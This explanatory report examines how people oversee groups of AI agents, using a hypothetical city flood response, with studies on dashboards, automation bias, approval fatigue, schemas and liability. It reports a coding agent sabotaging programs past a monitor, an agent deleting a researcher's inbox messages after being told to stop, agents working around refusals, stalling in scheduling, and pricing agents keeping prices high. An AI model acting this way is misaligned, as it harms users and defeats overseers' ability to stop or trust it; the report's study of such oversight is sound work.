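Long and colleagues tested a tool for supervising coding agents. It combined a planning screen, a record of each agent's work and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers completed similar sets of tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished 63% more tasks per minute and, at their busiest, ran about one more agent at once. On a seven-point scale, their ratings for noticing when an agent had finished or needed help rose from 3.6 to 6.2.

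The tool hardly changed participants' sense of control (3.9 without it, 4.3 with it) or their success at redirecting agents. Some said they had stopped following the details, and one described "giving up my internal representation". The test was small and used short tasks, so it could have missed a modest improvement in control. But the results suggest that a dashboard could help the duty officer notice that the traffic agent has stalled without helping the officer decide what the agent should do next.

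### Accepting work that looks right

People can fail to catch an agent's mistakes even when they check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work could contain silent defects, which produce no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but missed defects because they never made the check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, an officer reviewing a flood warning might check its wording, district and time but not whether the river gauge behind it is working.

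Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their program. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Adding an agent to check the others may therefore achieve little if the person supervising them dismisses its warnings.

Two known biases contribute to such failures, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The officer's screen could therefore show the gauge reading and the photographs first, and reveal the recommendation only after the officer has made an estimate. This would take longer, so it would suit a phone alert better than a change to the traffic lights.

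People can also trust a system too little. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research in several fields, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) describe users who reject an accurate system after one visible error. They also warn that detailed explanations can overload people and push them towards accepting the system's answer. By contrast, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026, AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. Short explanations may help where long ones don't, but the pooled results can't confirm this.

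Repeated approval requests make users less likely to check each one carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but can permit any code inside the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A city that removed approvals because its officer always said yes could therefore be mistaking fatigue or time pressure for trust.

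### False alarms and later warnings

Agents make it cheaper to draft warnings, so a city may send more of them, including more false ones. Whether this would make residents ignore later warnings is disputed. Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Researchers compare areas by their false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all warnings

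Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for other factors. A typical difference in the ratio between areas (one standard deviation) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, the study counted casualties but did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

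Within a month of a warning, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, but the county's ratio did not predict how common people believed false alarms were. If false alarms do discourage people, the effect may not depend on people knowing how many there have been.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to act. However, the counties' average ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so many counties near the maximum, any effect would be hard to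 detect.

The studies also provide little evidence about delay. In Carnation, a town where a siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. A survey that asked only whether she had acted could show no change, although the wait might matter a great deal in a flood. Her account doesn't show how common this is. Overall, the evidence gives the city some reason to avoid needless alerts, but not enough to justify withholding a warning when lives are probably at risk.

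### Seeing, predicting and directing a group

According to research on human-agent teams, an agent that works with people must be observable, so that others can see its status, intentions and knowledge; predictable, so that they can rely on what it will do when they plan their own actions; and directable, so that they can change what it does. These requirements are harder to meet with a group of agents.

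A clear log may be enough to make one agent observable. With several agents, the officer also needs to see which of them have received the latest forecast and where their reports conflict. If four screens all showed "working", the officer could not tell from them that the messaging agent was still using the weather agent's previous estimate.

Agents are harder to predict as a group because their possible responses multiply. If each of the city's four agents has five likely responses to a rising river, the officer can learn all 20, but these can combine in 5⁴, or 625, ways. The city can't rehearse every combination, so it should test the dangerous ones, such as a closed bridge with no diversion.

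Directability can fail even with one agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. When one participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent tried another approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In a group, a refused agent might pass the job to another agent that has permission. A change of plan has to reach every agent before any of them acts on the old plan, and the officer may have no authority over an agent that belongs to someone else.

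### Whether a person should approve every action

The first argument for having people approve every action is that they know things agents don't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists reasons other than correcting errors for letting people steer agents, including the person's preferences, expertise and ability to respond when circumstances change. For example, a duty officer may know that a shelter's back door floods when no agent has a record of it. Yan's experiment also gives some support for approving everything, which blocked the most unrequested actions and took only 22 seconds longer than letting a model decide which actions to refer to a person. Agents sometimes ask for a decision themselves, as when agents with incompatible instructions asked a person to settle their dispute.

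Critics argue that such approval is either too slow or approval in name only. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. At that speed, an approver can probably keep up only by leaving some of the output unread. Approvers are still blamed, at least informally, for mistakes they had no real chance to catch.

Yan's figures allow a rough estimate of how useful approval is. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, but also about 6% of the actions that the task required. Suppose a duty officer is equally accurate, and 10 of every 100 warnings the agents draft are wrong. The officer stops six of the wrong warnings and about five of the 90 right ones. If a missed warning does more harm than a false one, approval then does more harm than good, even before counting the delay. If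 the agents improve so that only five warnings in 100 are wrong, the officer stops three wrong ones and between five and six right ones.

A trained officer with five minutes and a working river gauge should do much better than a volunteer who spends eight seconds on each decision. Approval therefore helps most when the officer receives few requests and has information that the agents don't. Phone alerts meet both conditions, because the city sends few of them and the officer can call someone at the river before deciding. Hundreds of small changes to traffic lights meet neither, so the officer would do better to set limits on them beforehand and watch for problems.

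## Proposed rules and safeguards, and how far they have been tested

The duty officer can set limits for the city's agents, but not for the roads authority's agent or the assistants on residents' phones. Reid and colleagues therefore sort safeguards by who can apply them. They let each organisation choose which safeguards to use, since a check that makes sense for phone alerts may cost too much for traffic lights.

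### When one organisation runs every agent

If the city owns all four agents, it can apply most safeguards itself. It can check the final warning against the original task, limit how many helpers an agent may start, and make sure shutting down an agent also shuts down its helpers. It can also add known errors to the duty officer's queue and measure how many the officer catches.

Reid and colleagues count structured hand-offs among the most valuable of these measures. For each hand-off, the designers write a schema, which lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field can take. For the closure of Mill Bridge, the schema might require the closing time, the vehicles affected and the diversion. Software checks each message before the messaging agent receives it and rejects any with an empty field. Without the schema, the traffic agent could write only "Mill Bridge closing at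 five", and the messaging agent might make up a plausible diversion.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot fills in a form instead, the booking cannot go ahead until the chatbot has asked the contractor for the missing airport and cabin class.

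The form works only because the chatbot leaves those fields empty. If it guessed "head office", the request would pass the check and the guess would look like a fact. The schema should probably also require a source for each value, as the river alert did.

The evidence for schemas is mostly indirect. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of failures in teams of agents arise between the agents, but this doesn't measure how many of those failures a schema would prevent. The hidden-profile experiments give better support, because groups improved greatly once the harness attached each agent's facts automatically, though somebody had already picked out the facts that mattered.

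### When organisations have to agree

A schema is less reliable between organisations. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The order passes every format check, but the buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. The two firms need a shared vocabulary, joint tests and a procedure for disputes, and neither can impose these on the other.

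Organisations whose agents interact need records that both sides trust. Each organisation can log what its agents do and sign the log with a cryptographic key, so that others can verify who signed it and detect later changes. A common identity system links each agent to its owner, which lets an investigator join the separate logs into one sequence.

However, a signature commits the signer to a version of events without proving that it is true. In a dispute like Valencia's, the river authority's log could list a message that never arrived. If the region's software returned a signed receipt for every message, the authority could prove delivery, although nobody could prove that an official had read the message.

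Some problems are visible only to whoever runs the shared system. For example, a marketplace operator can tell whether every seller's agent is raising prices together. Sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to volunteer their data, so Reid and colleagues suggest making disclosure a condition of taking part.

### In the open

In an open environment, nobody can require an agent to identify itself. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Websites once had a similar problem, but Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, now issues the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity, and it has become almost universal. No organisation has the funding or standing to do the same for agents.

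Reputation systems depend on identifying who is behind each agent. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. For example, a fraudster could register 50 agents that all praise a fake shelter-booking service, and a system that counts endorsements would show 50 satisfied customers. If credentials tied all 50 agents to one person, the system could count their endorsements as one. But the issuer would have to make sure that nobody obtained a second set of credentials, and a family leaving home in a hurry may not have its documents. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that solves both problems.

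Withdrawing a credential is also hard, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead. If a credential lasts 24 hours, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. A one-hour credential cuts this to 30 minutes, but a legitimate agent then has to renew it 24 times a day, even during a power cut.

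Progress has come where rules already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. The card network already binds all three by contract, so this is closer to a federation than to an open environment.

Nobody can halt agents across several platforms. The pause that ended the 2010 crash in futures prices worked because one exchange controlled the trading. If residents' assistants overwhelmed ten booking sites, each site could stop only its own traffic. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear whether an operator would have legal protection if it halted a whole network.

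If the city acts alone, its best option is to restrict what its agents can do. The agent that answers strangers should have no access to the phone alerts and should treat every incoming message as unverified. This makes the agent safer but less useful, since it can't act on a true report until somebody checks it.

### A social harness

Chugh and colleagues, whose agents often failed to arrange meetings, propose a five-layer "social harness" to manage an agent's dealings with other people's agents. One of their failed runs shows what each layer could contribute. The professor's agent booked a staff meeting for Wednesday at ten. A faulty agent acting for Mara, a teaching assistant, then asked to postpone, and the professor's agent cancelled the booking.

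| Layer | What it would do | Likely effect on the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Sign each message and link the sender to a known principal | Little, since the request really came from Mara's agent |
| 2. Reliable, ordered messages | Give everyone the same sequence and collect all replies before a decision | Little, since the order of messages wasn't the problem |
| 3. Personal firewall | Block messages that break a rule or exceed the sender's authority | Could block the request if a rule said who may postpone |
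| 4. Shared norms | Set who speaks next, how many must attend and who may postpone | Could save the booking if enough others were free |
| 5. Institutions | Keep signed records, investigate and impose penalties | Too late for this meeting, but could expose repeated stalling |

Only the ordered group channel, part of the second layer, has been tested experimentally. As described earlier, it greatly reduced the number of messages between honest agents, but it did not stop stalling. With five assistants and every agent on GPT-5.4, honest groups using the channel succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 10% for groups with one stalling agent. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, adding a stalling agent lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%. These rates are rough, but they fit the expectation that ordering messages won't help against an agent that keeps making excuses.

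Chugh and colleagues want the second layer to go further and let an agent's model run only when it is that agent's turn. Otherwise an agent might delete a calendar entry while writing a reply that the harness later discards. But taking turns would be slow. If 20 agents each needed five seconds, one round would take 100 seconds, and the firewall's checks would add to that. They haven't yet measured this delay.

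The firewall may also be easy to fool, because it would use a separate run of a language model to judge whether a message is appropriate. In the scheduling experiments, agents accepted false claims that an appointment had been cancelled, and a firewall using the same model might accept them too. A fixed rule, such as "only the professor may postpone", would be harder to bypass with a persuasive message.

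The norms therefore look like the most useful layer against this failure. Programmers could write them formally enough for software to check in advance that a discussion must eventually end. But the norms could have gaps, and Chugh and colleagues list incomplete rules as an open question.

### Sandbox economies

Agents that share scarce resources, such as shelter beds, need rules for dividing them as well as rules for discussion. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, considers markets for this purpose. It calls a market among agents a "sandbox economy" and describes it by its origin and its permeability. A sandbox economy can be designed deliberately or grow gradually without a plan. Its permeability is how easily money and disturbances pass between it and the human economy.

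If the city issued tokens that agents could spend only on shelter beds, the market would be deliberate and fairly impermeable. An unplanned, permeable market would form if thousands of assistants bid for hotel rooms with their users' bank cards. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards this second kind, which in practice is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

The main reason for a boundary is to contain a crash. A runaway price in dollars could leave families without a room, whereas in tokens it would only be a nuisance. Hotels would have to cooperate to maintain the boundary, because one that refused money from agents would lose bookings to those that accepted it, so none has a reason to go first. Complete isolation wouldn't work for the city either, because the tokens have to buy real beds.

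An auction could allocate the beds. Each household could bid with an equal budget of 100 tokens, because the rich would win if bids were in money. A family with a wheelchair user could spend most of its tokens on a ground-floor room, and a family with a dog could save them for a shelter that takes pets.

Equal tokens would not prevent richer users from having stronger agents. Reid and colleagues describe how this advantage could grow, as capable agents earn more money, which buys computing power that makes them more capable. Stronger agents got better prices in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings.

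The design of the auction can reduce this advantage. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a room is worth 60 tokens to a household and the best rival bid is 45. The household's agent wins the room for 45 whether it bids 50 or 60, but loses it if it bids 40. If the best rival bid were 80, a bid of 100 would win, but the household would pay 80 tokens for a room worth 60 to it. The agent can't do better than bid 60, so a cleverer agent has no advantage.

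This holds for a single auction in which tokens have a fixed value to the household. If the city held several auctions in one night, each agent would have to decide how many tokens to save, and a stronger agent might do this better. The city could give every household the same simple bidding program. It would also need a way for people without an agent to bid, perhaps by phone.

### One authority or several

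Somebody has to issue the tokens, run the auction and hear complaints. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues for dividing such powers among institutions. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's idea that a person who authorises a representative is bound by the representative's agreements. By that reasoning, a person has authorised each deal an agent makes. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on usual prices and standard terms that no person authorised.

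Baronchelli cites simulated markets in which pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions affected how high prices went. He also cites research in which AI assistants tended to prefer products and papers described by a language model to those described by people. People without an agent could therefore be at a disadvantage under rules that nobody chose.

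Baronchelli expects a few companies to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. The result would be several sovereigns, rather than the single one Hobbes proposed as a remedy for disorder. Baronchelli prefers dividing powers among different institutions, as existing markets do. He judges such arrangements by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put things right.

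A single operator has clear advantages in an emergency because it can use all the safeguards that work inside one organisation, including a complete log and an immediate halt. Nobody has to negotiate the meaning of terms such as "closed" during a flood. But one bad decision then applies everywhere, and the operator may end up investigating its own mistakes.

Valencia's experience supports both unified and divided control. A single operator might have closed some of the gaps between agencies, but because the region alone controlled the phone alerts, no other agency could send one. A sensible compromise would be to give one operator the powers needed within minutes, such as closing bridges, and divide the slower ones. The city could run the agents during the storm, while an independent body kept copies of the logs and heard complaints. A second agency could also have the power to send an alert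 if the first did not respond.

### Standards and law

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, announced an initiative on AI agents that includes work on their security and identity. Common standards would help organisations whose agents come from different suppliers. Standards alone would not fill the gap in open environments, because someone must also issue the credentials they specify. In August, Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had taken on setting up an issuer.

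The European Union's AI Act places duties on the suppliers and users of particular AI systems, and on the suppliers of general-purpose models. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management. In a European city, the traffic agent could therefore face strict requirements once the duties for high-risk uses take effect. The social media agent probably would not, even if its mistake caused the traffic agent to close the wrong bridge.

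If one company sold all four agents as a single product, a regulator could treat them as one system and expect the company to manage the risks of their interaction. When the agents have four separate owners, no single company supplies the whole system. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, but a hotel's agent that happens to contact the traffic agent isn't a component. Each supplier of a high-risk system must also address that system's foreseeable risks, which may include false messages from other agents. The Act therefore seems to cover some harms from interaction, but only through duties that apply to each system separately.

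The law on contracts is clearer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000. The contract may well bind the buyer, because the seller could not have known about the change. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the dispute.

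Liability for injuries is harder to assign. Suppose a driver is hurt on a flooded diversion after the weather agent used an old forecast, the social media agent misdated a picture and the traffic agent chose the wrong road. Many legal systems can hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole injury and let them divide the cost later. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, takes this approach to defective products. The driver doesn't have to prove exactly how much each company contributed to the injury, but still has to show a defect or a failure of care.

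Sometimes there may be neither, as with the four bridge agents that each followed a sensible rule and together trapped the city. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, raises the question of how to treat such a group when laws deal with individuals and organisations. List helped develop the idea that a collective such as a company can be an agent with its own goals. Treating a group of AI agents this way would let the driver sue it, but unlike a company, the group might have no money to pay damages.

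Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* argues instead for rules that hold people accountable for both what they intend an agent to do and how it carries out the task. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest assigning responsibility to named roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake. The storm city's agreement could require the city to pay injured residents first and then recover fixed shares from its partners. This would compensate the driver sooner, but the partners would have less reason to improve their agents because their shares are fixed.

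### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who can act | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hand-offs | Missing or vague details | One organisation, or partners by agreement | Mostly indirect, from studies of how teams fail |
| Automatic sharing of facts | Agents withhold what others need | Whoever controls the harnesses | Strong in small experiments, where accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for one model |
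| Shared vocabulary | The same word means different things | Partners by agreement | Plausible examples, but no trial reported by Reid and colleagues |
| Signed logs and receipts | Disputes over who sent what | Partners by agreement | The cryptography is well established, but it can't prove that a record is true |
| Ordered group channel | Agents act on different versions of a discussion | Whoever runs the channel | Far fewer messages, mixed effects on success, no protection against stalling |
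| Norms for a task | Stalling and endless exchanges | The people whose agents take part | Untested as part of the social harness |
| Verified identity | One party poses as many | A trusted issuer, which doesn't yet exist for open environments | Mature standards, but no wide use among agents |
| Automatic pause | Runaway feedback loops | The operator of each platform | Worked on a futures exchange in 2010, with no equivalent across platforms |
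| Token auction | Many agents compete for scarce places | The city or another organiser | Sound theory for a single auction, but untested in an evacuation |
| Human approval | Serious actions that nobody wanted | The agent's principal | Volunteers blocked 60% of unrequested actions in one experiment |
| Liability agreed in advance | Injured people can't identify who is at fault | Partners by contract, or lawmakers | No direct evidence that it makes groups of agents safer |
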